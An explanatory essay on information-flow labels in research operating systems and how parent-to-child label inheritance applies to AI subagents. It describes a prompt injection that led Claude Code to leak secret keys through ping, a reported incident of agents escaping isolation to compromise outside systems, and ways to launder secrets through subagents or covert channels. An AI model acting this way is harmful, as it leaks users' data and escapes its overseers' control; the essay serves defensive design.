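# How Labels Pass Between Parent and Child Processes, and What This Implies for AI Subagents

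## Labels, processes and subagents

Information-flow control is a branch of computer security that deals with where information goes after a program has obtained it. A system that uses it keeps a label for every running program and every file that records which secrets and untrusted sources may have influenced it. The system checks these labels before it lets information move. Three research operating systems, Asbestos, HiStar and Flume, work this way, and their designers had to decide what happens to a program's label when the program starts another one. Designers of AI agents face a similar decision, since an agent can create other agents to do parts of its work.

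### Processes and permissions

A process is a running program together with its memory, open files and permissions. The kernel, the core of the operating system, isolates processes from each other and carries out their requests to read a file or use the network. A process creates another by making a request to the kernel. The original process is called the parent and the new one is called the child.

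Child processes differ in how much they inherit from their parents. On Unix, `fork` makes a child that copies its parent in nearly every respect, including memory, and the child then usually calls `exec` to load a different program. A spawn call, such as `posix_spawn` or CreateProcess on Windows, starts the new program directly. CreateProcess takes ten parameters and many optional flags that specify the child's state. Baumann, Appavoo and colleagues (2019), in *A fork() in the road*, trace the copying to convenience, since the first Unix fork took 27 lines of assembly code. They grant that fork suits a command shell, which can close files and drop permissions in the child before the new program loads. But they object on security grounds that a forked child inherits everything by default, so the programmer has to remember to close files and scrub secrets from memory. This breaks the principle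 of least privilege, under which a program holds only the permissions its task needs.

Limiting the child's permissions controls which files it can open, but not what it does with their contents. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described a customer who gives data to a service program that someone else owns. Even if the system blocks every unauthorized access, the service can leak that data. It can store the data until its owner calls it, write the data to a file, send a message, or encode the data in the bill. It can also signal another process by opening and closing files in a pattern or by varying its load on the machine. Lampson's remedy included a transitivity rule: when a confined program (one that must not leak data) calls a program that the customer does not trust, the system must confine the called program as well.

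*Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues, 2011) gives a more familiar case. A virus scanner has to read all of a user's files, and its update program has to use the network to fetch new virus definitions. Both permissions are reasonable. But if an attacker controls both programs, the scanner can copy private data into the shared directory for temporary files, and the update program can send it out from there. Checking each permission separately misses this, because the problem is the path from the user's files to the network.

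### Labels as sets

A label describes such paths. Each entry in it that restricts where information may go, or what it may influence, is a taint, and each kind of taint is a category (called a tag in Flume and a compartment in Asbestos). Categories are used for secrecy, which limits who may learn the information, and for integrity, which limits what untrusted information may influence. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes secrecy in terms of who may observe the data, and integrity in terms of what sources influenced it.

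This example uses one category of each sort. Information in the category *payroll* could reveal salaries, so only payroll staff may learn it. Information in the category *supplier* could come from an unvetted web page, so it must not influence important decisions. A label is a set of categories, so there are four possible labels: {}, {payroll}, {supplier} and {payroll, supplier}.

The notation L1 ⊑ L2 means that information may flow from something labelled L1 to something labelled L2, because L2 is at least as restricted. When labels are sets of taints, ⊑ is the subset relation, so {payroll} ⊑ {payroll, supplier} is true, but {payroll} ⊑ {supplier} and {supplier} ⊑ {payroll} are both false. The join of two labels, written L1 ⊔ L2, is the least restricted label that carries all the restrictions of both. For sets of taints, the join is the union, so {payroll} ⊔ {supplier} = {payroll, supplier}.

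If a process reads the payroll file and then the supplier's page, its label becomes {payroll, supplier}. It can no longer post to a public noticeboard, which anyone may read or write to and whose label is {supplier}, because it might reveal a salary. It also can no longer write to the payroll ledger, whose label is {payroll}, because the unvetted page might have influenced the entry. These restrictions apply even if the process ignored both documents, because the label records everything that may have influenced it.

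HiStar and Flume use the same ordering but reverse the integrity half, writing it as a list of endorsements that a process loses when it reads something unendorsed. In *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System*, Krohn and Tromer give each Flume process p a secrecy set S(p) and an integrity set I(p). An unprivileged p can send to q only if S(p) ⊆ S(q) and I(q) ⊆ I(p).

### Denning's lattice

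The mathematics comes from Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. She started from a set of security classes (labels, in present terms), a relation specifying which class may flow to which, and an operator giving the class of a result computed from several inputs. She then showed that under modest assumptions these form a lattice, a partly ordered set in which any two elements have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound.

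Denning argues from consistency. If a program may copy *a* to *b* and then *b* to *c*, forbidding a direct copy from *a* to *c* would be pointless, so the flow relation has to be transitive. If two classes may each flow to the other, one of them is redundant. If an object may receive *a* and may also receive *b*, a program can send them there separately and combine them on arrival, so the object must be allowed to receive the combination too. The operator that combines classes is therefore the join. Denning illustrated labels as sets using three categories, for medical, financial and criminal records. In a second example, a database holds names in one class and salaries in another, and a clerk who may see only one of the two cannot receive a list that pairs them.

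Two practical results follow. A system that checks every single step has thereby checked every sequence of steps. It can also forget the details of what a process has read, because

A1 ⊑ B, A2 ⊑ B, …, An ⊑ B all hold exactly when A1 ⊔ A2 ⊔ … ⊔ An ⊑ B holds.

To decide where information may go, a system can keep one running label for a process instead of the whole list of its inputs. Denning allowed for this by letting the class of a process come from either the clearance of the user who owns it or the history of the classes it has accessed. In the second case, a label that the system raises automatically whenever the process receives tainted information is called a floating label. A clearance also sets an upper bound on the taint that a process may take on.

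Denning found that floating labels can miss a leak when a computation is split between two processes. Let *a* be a secret true-or-false value. The first process sets a public variable *c* to false, and changes it to true only if *a* is false. After it has finished, a second process sets *b* to false, and changes it to true only if *c* is false. At the end, *b* equals *a* but carries no taint. If *a* is true, the first process skips the write that would have tainted *c*, so the second reads a clean value. If *a* is false, *c* is tainted, but the second process skips its write to *b*, which stays false and untainted. Some mechanisms of the time never lowered a process's label, but this did not prevent the leak, because the first process's label vanished when the process ended. This is laundering, in which information passes through an intermediary and loses its taint. When the first process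 ends, Denning's solution taints every variable that process could have changed.

### Who may remove a taint

Joins only add restrictions, so a system with no way to remove them ends with most of its processes unable to communicate. Somebody has to hold a declassification privilege, the right to remove one category of taint. In centralized designs, as Krohn and Tromer describe them, only a trusted security officer can create categories or remove them. Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, gave this right to the owners of the data. In their example, medical researchers run patient records through another party's statistics package, which draws on its own private database. The result carries the restrictions of both sides. The package's owner can lift only its own restrictions, which lets the researchers read the result. Only the researchers can then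 release it to the public.

Flume and HiStar brought the idea to operating systems. Any process can create a category and gains the privilege to remove it. This is safe because a new category protects nothing yet, so its creator gains no power over others' data. For example, Zeldovich and colleagues run the open-source virus scanner ClamAV, more than 40,000 lines of code, under a 110-line program called *wrap*. The scanner takes on the user's secrecy category when it reads private files, and from then on neither it nor its helper programs can pass anything to the network. Only *wrap* holds the privilege to remove that category and report the result to the user's screen. To be confident that the scanner leaks nothing, the user has to trust the kernel and those 110 lines.

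### Agents and subagents

An AI agent consists of a language model and a harness, the ordinary software that runs the model and acts on its requests. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe the usual loop in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. The harness gives the model a transcript containing its instructions, the user's task, and all messages, tool calls and results so far. The model replies with text or with a request to call a tool, such as one that reads a file or sends an email. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the transcript and runs the model again, until the model gives a final answer. One of the tools may create another agent, called a subagent. Its task prompt is the text its parent writes to tell it what to do. A first agent and all its descendants form a spawn tree.

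The main danger is prompt injection, in which someone plants an instruction in material that the agent will read, and the model obeys it as though it came from the user. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of some emails, and one of the emails contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an attacker.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues for treating the model as an operating system treats an untrusted process, with the controls outside it. One of its cases resembles the virus scanner example. A prompt hidden in a code file directed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to read secret keys from a settings file and pass them to `ping`, a network command that the harness allowed without human approval. The address lookup then sent the keys to the attacker. The paper extends its argument to agents that nobody has attacked,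 and mentions the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, in internal evaluations with reduced safeguards, got around their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction between first access to data and the data's later influence and spread, which it assigns to information-flow control.

A model's reply may depend on anything in the transcript, and no one can reliably tell which parts. In this respect, a model is harder to track than a program. Costa and colleagues therefore label each reply with the join of the labels on everything in the model's context. They concede that this can be overly conservative. Under this rule, an agent has a single label for everything it has read, like a process in HiStar or Flume.

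### The payroll assistant, and four kinds of history

A company runs an assistant agent that handles foreign suppliers. The assistant reads a confidential payroll file. It then needs to get today's exchange rate from a public website and read an unvetted supplier's web page. Afterwards it emails the supplier and pays invoices, under a $1,000 spending limit of which $300 is already spent. It can do each of these jobs itself or create a subagent to do it.

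Whether a subagent should take over its parent's history is an ambiguous question, because the word covers four things. This is how they stand when the assistant has read the payroll file and is about to look up the exchange rate:

| | What it is | The assistant's |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The system's record of what may have influenced the agent | {payroll} |
| Transcript | The text that the model has in front of it | Instructions, the task, the salaries |
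| Powers | What the agent may do, including any right to remove a taint | Reading the file, browsing, sending email, paying invoices |
| Action log | The record, outside the model, of tool calls and their effects | Payments of 300 dollars |

These can differ. A subagent with an empty transcript may still be able to open the payroll file. Even a short task prompt may contain a salary if the assistant wrote it after reading the salaries. The join replaces a list of inputs, but it cannot replace the log, because the assistant's label is {payroll} whether it has spent 300 dollars or 900.

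Existing agent software sometimes moves several of the four at once. In OpenClaw, an agent framework, a subagent that an agent spawns as a session receives the parent's chat history and tool configuration, and the framework merges in the parent's authentication profiles as a fallback, as *When Child Inherits* (2026) reports. Transcript and powers go over in one act. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, handle each part by its own rule. A child branch starts with the parent's label and a snapshot of its transcript, the parent's pending approvals lapse at the fork, and the whole tree shares one log of completed effects. (They put the most restricted label at the bottom of their order, where Denning has it at the top.)

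A subagent can inherit the labels its parent has accumulated. The exchange-rate subagent would then start with {payroll}, and a strict system would not let it contact a public website, because the web request could contain a salary. Alternatively, the subagent can start with an empty label and a fresh transcript. It could then look up the rate, but an assistant under an attacker's influence could write a salary into the task prompt and have the subagent send it out. *AgentLoupe* (2026), a monitoring system for agents, uses both rules at different levels. A child process inherits its parent's label when it forks, while each independent prompt to the model begins a new causal chain, to keep labels from spreading to everything.

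The third answer is for the subagent to report its own history back to the assistant. When a subagent reads the supplier's page and returns a summary, the assistant's label rises to {payroll, supplier}, and a policy that bars unvetted influence on payments then stops the assistant from paying the invoice. Reporting back happens when the subagent finishes, so a harness can combine it with either of the other two answers, which apply when the subagent starts.

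## The label a new process starts with

In most labelled operating systems, a child process starts with its parent's label. The parent may add taints, within limits, but it may leave one out only if it holds the privilege to remove that taint. Trusted Solaris, a commercial version of the Unix system Solaris with labelled processes, also follows the basic rule. A new process inherits the label of the process that called `fork` to create it, according to Oracle's *Trusted Solaris Developer's Guide*.

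### The range of labels in HiStar

In HiStar, labels belong to threads. A thread is a single sequence of running instructions, and a program may have several. Zeldovich and colleagues give each thread T a label L(T) and a clearance C(T), which caps its taint. T may create a new thread T′ only if

L(T) ⊑ L(T′) ⊑ C(T′) ⊑ C(T).

HiStar's labels are more detailed than sets because they give each category a level from 0 to 3. Level 1 is the default and adds no restriction, level 2 is a weaker taint, and level 3 is a stronger one. Level 0 protects integrity, because an ordinary thread cannot modify an object at that level. Another level, ⋆, ranks below 0 and is for a thread that owns the category and may therefore remove its taint. L1 ⊑ L2 means that L2's level is at least as high as L1's in every category. Most threads have a clearance of 2 in most categories, so they can take on level 2 taint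 but not level 3.

The first inequality, L(T) ⊑ L(T′), requires the child to be at least as tainted as its parent in every category. If T is at level 3 for payroll data, T′ must be too. If T owns the payroll category, its level in that category is ⋆, the lowest, so the child can start untainted. This doesn't weaken security, because the owner could have released the payroll data anyway.

The second inequality, L(T′) ⊑ C(T′), keeps the child's label within the child's clearance. Without it, a thread could start with taint that it has no permission to take on.

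The third condition, C(T′) ⊑ C(T), stops a thread from getting around its own clearance by creating a child with a higher one. For example, the virus scanner's update program has a clearance of 2, so it cannot taint itself enough to read the files of a user, Bob, which are at level 3 in a category he owns. If the program could create a child with a clearance of 3, the child could read Bob's files. The child could not send them to the network, but it could leak them slowly, such as by varying its processor use to cause delays that an untainted program can measure.

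Together, the inequalities place the child's label between L(T) and C(T). A thread may raise its own label within the same range, so creating a child gives it no access to labels it could not have taken on itself. The rule also applies when the child creates its own children, so a grandchild is at least as tainted as the child and has no higher clearance. Lampson's transitivity rule for confined programs therefore holds for every descendant without anyone having to list the descendants.

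The rule is about threads because the HiStar kernel has no processes. It has six kinds of object: threads, address spaces (maps of a program's memory), segments (blocks of data), gates (entry points into other programs), containers (which resemble directories) and devices. A process is a convention in a library of ordinary code. The library builds a child by creating these objects one at a time, and the kernel checks the labels at every step. Zeldovich and colleagues counted the system calls (requests to the kernel) needed to fork a child, run a trivial program in it and wait for it to finish. HiStar needed 317, compared with 9 on Linux. A more direct spawn function reduced HiStar's count to 127.

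The advantage of this design is that process creation has no exemption from the label rules. The library runs with only the privileges of the program that uses it. A malicious program can replace the library with its own version of `fork`, but that version has to make the same kinds of requests to the kernel and pass the same checks.

### Copied labels in Asbestos and Flume

Asbestos gives each process two labels. The send label records its current taint, and the receive label limits the taint it can accept from others, much like a clearance. In *Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System*, Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues describe a user's command shell that has the user's taint in its send label and permission to receive that taint in its receive label. Any process the shell creates has the same taint and permission. In their web server, the part of a worker program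 that handles one user's request carries that user's taint, as do all its descendants, because they have "had the opportunity to see" the user's private data. This includes descendants that were never passed any of that data.

Flume lets the parent choose the child's starting labels, as Krohn, Yip and colleagues explain in *Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions*. Flume confines a process by routing most of its requests through a reference monitor, a program that checks labels. A confined process cannot use `fork`. Instead, it creates a child by calling `spawn` with a command line, some environment settings and a list of tokens that the child can exchange for communication channels. The parent can also specify the child's secrecy set S, integrity set I and set of capabilities O. If it specifies none of these, Flume copies the parent's. If it does specify them, Flume applies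 them only if the parent could have changed its own sets to match.

Each tag t has two capabilities: t⁺ is the right to add t to a label, and t⁻ is the right to remove it. Process p may change a label from L to L′ only if

{L′ − L}⁺ ∪ {L − L′}⁻ ⊆ O(p).

To start a child with label L′, a parent with label L needs t⁺ for every tag t that the child's label adds (L′ − L) and t⁻ for every tag t that it removes (L − L′). For example, a process whose secrecy set is {payroll} can start a child with an empty secrecy set only if it owns payroll⁻.

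The creator of a secrecy tag usually makes t⁺ available to everyone and restricts t⁻. Any process can then start a child with the taint, but few tainted processes can start one without it. If the creator also restricts t⁺, most processes can neither take on the taint nor give it to a child, which has much the same effect as a HiStar clearance.

In both HiStar and Flume, therefore, a child may start with any label that its parent could have given itself. Krohn and Tromer's mathematical model of Flume uses a simpler rule, under which a forked child starts with exactly its parent's S, I and O. The two rules allow much the same results, because the child can then use the capabilities it inherited to change its own labels. Oracle likewise advised Trusted Solaris programmers who needed to work at another level to fork a process and then change the child's label instead of the parent's. This kept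 data from the two levels in separate processes.

### Why an untainted child would launder the secret

Suppose a system let a parent labelled {payroll} create a child labelled {}, even though the parent had no right to remove the taint. The argument against this has four steps.

First, the parent may hold a salary, which is what the label {payroll} means. The system cannot tell from the process's memory whether it contains a salary, which might be encoded.

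Second, creating a process passes information from parent to child. A forked child receives a copy of its parent's memory. A child that Flume spawns receives less, since it starts with a new program and none of its parent's open files. But the parent still writes the command line and the environment settings, and either can hold a salary. The parent also chooses the program. If it can choose among 1,024 programs, the choice alone can convey ten bits, enough to specify any salary up to about $100,000 to the nearest hundred dollars.

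Third, it follows that the child may hold the salary too.

Fourth, a label has to record everything that may have influenced a process, so the label {} would be false. The system would rely on it and let the child send the salary over the network. This is laundering through the child. The parent never sends anything to the network, and the child never opens the payroll file, so checks on those two actions would not detect the leak.

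Most programs would never do this, but labels are meant for programs that nobody has audited, and a malicious one would need only a few extra lines of code to do it. If a system permits clean children in general, its labels protect against accidents at most.

The first step treats everything in the parent as secret. An operating system that supports existing programs has a single label for the whole process, so it has to assume that any part of the parent may have influenced the child. This can be too strict, since a payroll program may well keep the salaries in one part of its memory and build the child's command line from another. Some programming languages track labels for individual variables and could confirm that the command line doesn't depend on the salaries. Krohn and Tromer acknowledge this advantage, but point out that it requires rewriting applications in one of a few languages.

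### A child that receives nothing

A different objection to the second step is that a kernel could let a tainted parent create a clean child from one fixed program, with no arguments, settings, channels or copied memory. Nothing, it might seem, would then pass between them.

However, the parent still controls whether and when to create children, and how many to create. Suppose the fixed program fetches a public web page whose owner can see each request arrive. The parent can reveal to the owner that a salary is $52,000 by creating 52 children, even though none of the children has access to the salary.

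If the children inherit their parent's label, they cannot contact the web page, and this leak stops. However, other processes on the same machine may still be able to detect that the children exist, which is a less obvious leak. Krohn and Tromer give an example based on process IDs, the numbers a system uses to identify its processes. On a system that assigns IDs in sequence, an untainted process creates a child and records its ID. A tainted process then creates *k* children. The untainted process creates another child and can calculate *k* from the gap between its two children's IDs.

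Flume therefore chooses process IDs at random from a large range and hides the sequential ones that Linux assigns. Krohn and Tromer show that this still does not isolate processes perfectly, because once a tainted process has taken an ID, an untainted process can no longer receive it. In their model, the kernel computes each ID with a secret random function whose input includes the creator's labels, so processes with different labels never compete for the same ID. The IDs must be 320 bits long for the system to carry out up to 2⁸⁰ operations with a failure probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. For practical use, Krohn and Tromer suggest a shorter cryptographic code.

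HiStar treats even the existence of a thread as information. A thread must put each new object in a container that it has permission to write to. A thread with the payroll taint therefore cannot put its child in an untainted container, where an untainted program could find it. Other threads can learn that the child exists only if they can read its container.

A child's exit also reveals information. Under strict rules, an untainted shell could never be notified that its tainted child had finished, so it would never return to the command prompt. HiStar's library therefore lets the shell give the child a special gate, which the child can use to signal that it is about to exit. Zeldovich and colleagues call this an information leak and let the category's owner decide whether to allow it.

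None of this removes leaks through timing. A tainted process can slow the machine down by creating many busy children, and an untainted process can measure the slowdown. Krohn and Tromer's proof does not cover the processor or other hardware. For Asbestos, Efstathopoulos and colleagues aimed only to make leaks through shared system state require at least two cooperating processes, so that a later version could slow such leaks by limiting how fast programs create processes.

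The objection is therefore partly right. A child that receives nothing can leak far less than one that receives a command line, and a limit on process creation would reduce the leak further. Accepting a leak that small might be reasonable, but it means releasing some of the secret, so the choice belongs to whoever holds the declassification privilege, as with HiStar's exit gate.

### A child created before the parent reads the secret

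A child process inherits the label its parent has when it creates the child. In HiStar and Flume, only the process itself can change its label afterwards. If a parent labelled {} creates a child and then reads the payroll file, the parent's label becomes {payroll} and the child's stays {}.

The laundering argument does not apply here because its first step is false. The parent held no salary data when it created the child, so it could not have passed any on. To tell the child a salary later, the parent would have to send a message or write to something the child can read. The system checks each of these actions separately and refuses both because {payroll} ⊑ {} is false.

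The child is therefore safe, but it needs complete instructions at the start because the parent cannot correct them later. The parent may not even be able to stop the child, since Flume lets a parent signal its child only when their labels permit it.

Flume programs follow the same order with files. A process that has read a secret cannot create a file in a less secret directory, because the file's name and existence could reveal something about the secret. So a process first creates empty files with restrictive labels, then raises its own label, reads the secret and writes its results into those files.

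Removing a taint from the parent also doesn't remove it from a child that already exists. Suppose the parent reads the payroll file, creates the child, and later uses a privilege to remove its own payroll taint. The child keeps the taint because it may still hold payroll data it received at creation. Two children of the same parent can therefore do identical work but have different labels, depending on when the parent created them.

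### A child more tainted than its parent

In both HiStar and Flume, a parent can start a child with taints that the parent lacks. HiStar's rule is a set of inequalities, so the two labels need not be equal, and Flume's rule lets the parent add tags. This is safe because information may always flow from a less restricted process to a more restricted one. A user can therefore run an untrusted program on secret data without tainting the parent.

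Krohn and colleagues describe a user, Bob, who has downloaded a text editor that might secretly post his files on the web. His private files carry the tag *b*. Bob's shell has an empty secrecy set and owns *b*⁻, so it can show his files on his terminal. It starts the editor with the secrecy set {*b*} and without *b*⁻. The editor can open Bob's files and save changes to them, but it cannot send them over the network. The shell can set this label in advance, which is useful because an ordinary editor has no code for requesting a new label from Flume. HiStar's *wrap* program starts the virus scanner with an extra taint for the same reason.

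A HiStar program can also create a tainted copy of a running service. Zeldovich and colleagues describe a client that wants a service to timestamp and sign its data but does not trust the service to keep the data private. The client creates a new category and enters the service's code with a thread tainted in that category. The thread can read the service's memory but cannot modify it, so it makes a tainted copy and continues there. In effect, the service has forked into an untainted parent and a tainted child. The child can sign the data and return the result to the client, but it cannot reveal the data to anyone else.

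The tainted copy's changes cannot reach the original service. This is harmless if the service keeps no records between requests, but a service that maintains a shared record, such as a running count of its signatures, would lose the update. Zeldovich and colleagues say that such services may prefer to refuse tainted calls.

### Integrity

The laundering argument also applies to integrity, where the concern is influence rather than secrets. If an unvetted web page may have influenced the parent, it may also have influenced the parent's choice of the child's program and arguments. A clean label would mark the child as more trustworthy than the process that started it.

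If labels are sets of taints, the same rule applies, so a parent labelled {supplier} has to give its children at least {supplier}. Suppose the payroll assistant has read the supplier's page and a policy now stops it from paying invoices. It cannot avoid the policy by creating a subagent to pay them, because the subagent would start with the same taint. For Flume's endorsements, the rule is reversed. The child's integrity set may contain only endorsements that the parent has or owns the right to add.

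Krohn and colleagues illustrate that exception with an administrator, Charlie, who wants to edit a file that controls which programs run with full privileges when the computer starts. He worries that he might open a malicious editor with a familiar name, or a good editor that loads a corrupted library. An integrity tag *v* marks files that the software's vendor has certified, and a trusted program called the certifier owns *v*⁺. The certifier creates a child with *v* in its integrity set. The child gives up *v*⁺ and then tries to start Charlie's editor. From then on it can read only files endorsed with *v*, including the editor's program file and libraries. If someone has replaced the editor with an uncertified one, it will not load.

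The example also shows that the program file itself can influence the new process, an influence the laundering argument left aside. Even a completely trustworthy parent can start a corrupted program. Flume therefore applies its ordinary permission checks when it opens the program file for a new process, and the child's starting label has to account for both the program and the parent. Trusted Solaris likewise required a process to have access to a program's file before running it.

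### The exchange-rate child

In the running example, the assistant has read the payroll file and has the label {payroll}. Suppose it has no privilege to remove that label. It creates a subagent with the task prompt "Find today's exchange rate between dollars and euros."

Of the four possible labels, only {payroll} and {payroll, supplier} satisfy L(parent) ⊑ L(child), because {} and {supplier} would drop the payroll taint. The subagent starts with {payroll} by default, then asks the harness to contact the public website. Flume models everything outside its control, including remote computers, as a process with permanently empty labels, and a harness that followed Flume would do the same. Since {payroll} ⊑ {} is false, the harness refuses the request. Creating a subagent therefore does not let the assistant reach a website it could not contact itself.

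The subagent inherits the assistant's label even though its prompt contains no salary, because the harness cannot determine whether the salary influenced what the assistant wrote. If the assistant can ask about any of 128 currencies, its choice can convey seven bits, and the website's owner would see which currency the subagent looked up. Giving the subagent a fresh transcript does not solve this. A subagent that receives only a task prompt is much like a process that Flume spawns with only a command line, and Flume still copies the parent's label to that process by default.

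The assistant can get the exchange rate without any privilege if it creates the subagent before it reads the payroll file. The subagent then starts with the label {} and can contact the website. It can also deliver its answer after the assistant has read the salaries, since {} ⊑ {payroll}. The assistant only has to know in advance that it will need the rate, and for which currencies.

This is easy for a supplier's invoice, because the currency is printed on it. It would be harder if the currency depended on the payroll file, for example on the country where a certain employee is paid. The request would then reveal something from the file no matter which process sent it, and only someone with the right to remove the payroll taint could allow the request.

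## How labels change when parent and child communicate

Suppose the assistant creates the exchange-rate subagent early, with the label {}, then reads the payroll file and sends the subagent a question about a second currency. The system cannot deliver this message and leave the subagent's label at {}. Asbestos delivers such messages and raises the receiver's label automatically, but this automatic change can itself leak secrets. HiStar and Flume instead withhold the information until the receiver has raised its own label.

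### Floating labels in Asbestos

Efstathopoulos and colleagues trace floating labels to the high-water-mark model of the ADEPT-50, a late-1960s computer system. In that model, a program's label could rise to a higher level of secrecy but could not fall back. Asbestos applies the same idea to categories that any process can create.

Asbestos processes communicate by sending messages to ports, each of which belongs to one receiving process. Process P, with send label P_S, may send to process Q, with receive label Q_R, only if

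P_S ⊑ Q_R.

When the message arrives, the kernel changes Q's send label:

Q_S ← Q_S ⊔ P_S.

The check compares P's current taint with the most taint that Q may accept. The update then adds P's taint to Q's, because Q may now hold any information that P held.

Asbestos labels use levels from ⋆ to 3, a scale that HiStar later adopted. The join takes the higher of the two levels in each category. By default, a send label has level 1 and a receive label has level 2. Because these defaults differ, the creator of a category can choose between two policies. If it marks its secrets at level 3, no process can receive them until someone with privilege over the category raises that process's receive level to 3. If it marks them at level 2, any process can receive them by default, and only processes that must not receive them, such as the one that controls the network, need a lower receive level.

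Suppose the payroll category uses level 2. The assistant has read the payroll file, and the subagent has not. The process that controls the network has its receive level for payroll set to 1. The assistant sends the subagent its question about the second currency:

| | Payroll | Every other category |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's send label | 2 | 1 |
| Subagent's receive label | 2 | 2 |
| Subagent's send label before the message | 1 | 1 |
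| Subagent's send label after the message | 2 | 1 |
| Network's receive label | 1 | 2 |

The message passes the check because 2 ≤ 2 for payroll and 1 ≤ 2 for everything else. The subagent's payroll level then rises to max(1, 2) = 2. When it tries to look up the rate, the kernel blocks the request because the subagent's payroll level of 2 is higher than the network's level of 1. The subagent has lost web access just by receiving a question.

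Some processes need to receive secrets without accumulating taint. A process that owns a category stays at level ⋆ in that category whatever it receives. Efstathopoulos and colleagues give the example of a file server that owns every user's category, so it can handle all their files. Its replies would then carry no taint, so Asbestos lets a sender add taint to a single message. The server uses this to mark each file it returns with the category of the user it belongs to.

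A parent may also need to communicate with a child without taking on the child's taint. In another example, a mail reader starts an untrusted program to open an attachment. The mail reader has to accept taint from the file system, but it should not accept any from the attachment program. Each port therefore has its own label, which can lower the receiver's taint limit for messages that arrive there. The mail reader can give the attachment program a port with a low limit, and if the program becomes too tainted, the kernel drops its messages.

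An Asbestos `send` can report success even if the message never arrives, so the sender does not find out about the failure. If the kernel reported failures, two processes could communicate through the delivery reports, with success meaning 1 and failure meaning 0. The kernel also cannot determine the outcome when the message is sent, because the receiver's labels may change before the receiver collects it.

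### Self-tainting in HiStar

HiStar threads communicate mainly through shared objects, such as blocks of memory. A thread may read an object only if the object's label is ⊑ its own. To write to an object, the thread must be able to read it, and the thread's label must be ⊑ the object's. A thread that owns no categories can therefore write only to objects whose label exactly matches its own.

If a parent labelled {payroll} leaves a message in a block of memory labelled {payroll}, a child labelled {} cannot read it. The child must first ask for a higher label, within its clearance, because the kernel does not raise the label automatically when the child tries to read. The lowest label that lets the child read the message is the join of its own label and the block's, which here is {payroll}.

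The child has to know which taint to request. Most objects in HiStar have fixed labels, and a thread can read an object's label if it can read the container that holds the object. The child can therefore check which taint a message would require before reading it. Threads are an exception because their labels change. If any thread could read another's label, a tainted thread could send a signal by raising its own label. HiStar therefore lets a thread read another thread's label only if the reader is at least as tainted as the other thread, ignoring categories the reader owns.

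When a thread raises its label, its existing memory keeps the old label, so the thread can still read that memory but can no longer write to it. HiStar gives each thread one page of memory that it can always write to. The thread can use this page as temporary working space while it moves the rest of its memory into a copy with the higher label.

Zeldovich and colleagues claim that HiStar shows an operating system can track information through changing labels "without the taint mechanism itself leaking information". The claim depends on the thread committing to the taint before it sees the secret.

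### Capabilities and endpoints in Flume

In Flume, unlike in Asbestos, receiving a message never changes a process's label. A running process changes its own label, under the same rule that governs a child's starting label. It needs t⁺ for each tag t it adds and t⁻ for each tag t it removes. The subagent can therefore usually add *payroll* at any time, but it needs *payroll*⁻ to remove it.

Privileged processes have more freedom. If a process owns both t⁺ and t⁻, it could remove the tag, send a message and add the tag back. Flume saves it the trouble by allowing the message directly. If D(p) is the set of tags for which p owns both capabilities, p may send to q when

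S(p) − D(p) ⊆ S(q) ∪ D(q) and I(q) − D(q) ⊆ I(p) ∪ D(p).

This rule is convenient but risky, because any message from a privileged process may release a secret, even if the programmer meant to release secrets through only one channel. The system also silently drops messages that break the rule, as Asbestos does, so a programmer who sets a label wrongly sees only that the message never arrives.

Krohn and colleagues address both problems with endpoints. Unix gives each process a numbered file descriptor for each file, pipe or network connection it has open. Flume attaches an endpoint to each of these descriptors, with its own secrecy and integrity sets. By default these match the process's own. The process may set them differently, but only within its privileges. An endpoint *e* for reading is safe if

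(S(e) − S(p)) ∪ (I(p) − I(e)) ⊆ D(p),

and an endpoint for writing is safe if

(S(p) − S(e)) ∪ (I(e) − I(p)) ⊆ D(p).

For example, a process labelled {payroll} needs both capabilities for *payroll* to write through an endpoint labelled {}. By setting the endpoint's label to {}, the process marks that descriptor as the only one through which it releases payroll data.

Messages then pass between endpoints under the simple rule for unprivileged processes: data may go from *e* to *f* if S(e) ⊆ S(f) and I(f) ⊆ I(e). Krohn and colleagues prove that this never allows more than the rule for processes. For secrecy, the argument is one line:

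S(p) − D(p) ⊆ S(e) ⊆ S(f) ⊆ S(q) ∪ D(q).

The first and last steps hold because both endpoints are safe, and the middle one holds because the message is.

Endpoints also make errors visible. An endpoint's safety depends only on the process's own labels and capabilities, so Flume can explain a refusal without revealing anything about another process.

A parent and a child with different labels can use endpoints to communicate in both directions. For example, Bob's shell, which owns both capabilities for his tag *b*, can exchange messages with the tainted editor it started. Two pipes connect them, one in each direction, and all four endpoints have the secrecy set {*b*}, while the shell's own label stays empty. If the shell tried to give up *b*⁻, its endpoints would become unsafe, so Flume would refuse and report the reason. Even a one-way Unix pipe needs this arrangement to be reliable, because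 the pipe also carries information back to the sender about when the receiver has fallen behind.

Network connections get an endpoint whose sets are empty and cannot change. A process that holds one can take on a secrecy tag only if it can also remove that tag. If the assistant has an open connection to a website and asks to add *payroll*, Flume refuses the change until the assistant closes the connection. In Asbestos, with *payroll* at level 2, the assistant would read the file successfully, but Asbestos would silently drop its later messages to the network. Flume's refusal is easier to handle because it comes before the read, when the assistant can still finish its work on the web.

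### How a floating label leaks

Floating labels can leak information because they let one process control whether another becomes tainted. Krohn and Tromer base their criticism of Asbestos on this leak. Suppose a tainted process knows one secret bit and uses it to decide whether to send a message to an untainted helper. If it sends the message, the kernel taints the helper, which can then no longer report to untainted processes. An untainted observer expecting a report therefore learns the bit from whether one arrives.

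The kernel follows its rules throughout. The observer has received messages only from an untainted process, or none at all, so its label remains {}. The absence of a message reveals the secret, but the rule Q_S ← Q_S ⊔ P_S applies only to messages that arrive. Denning's leak between two processes has the same structure, since it also relies on a write that does not happen. Krohn and Tromer credit her with the first warning about changing labels.

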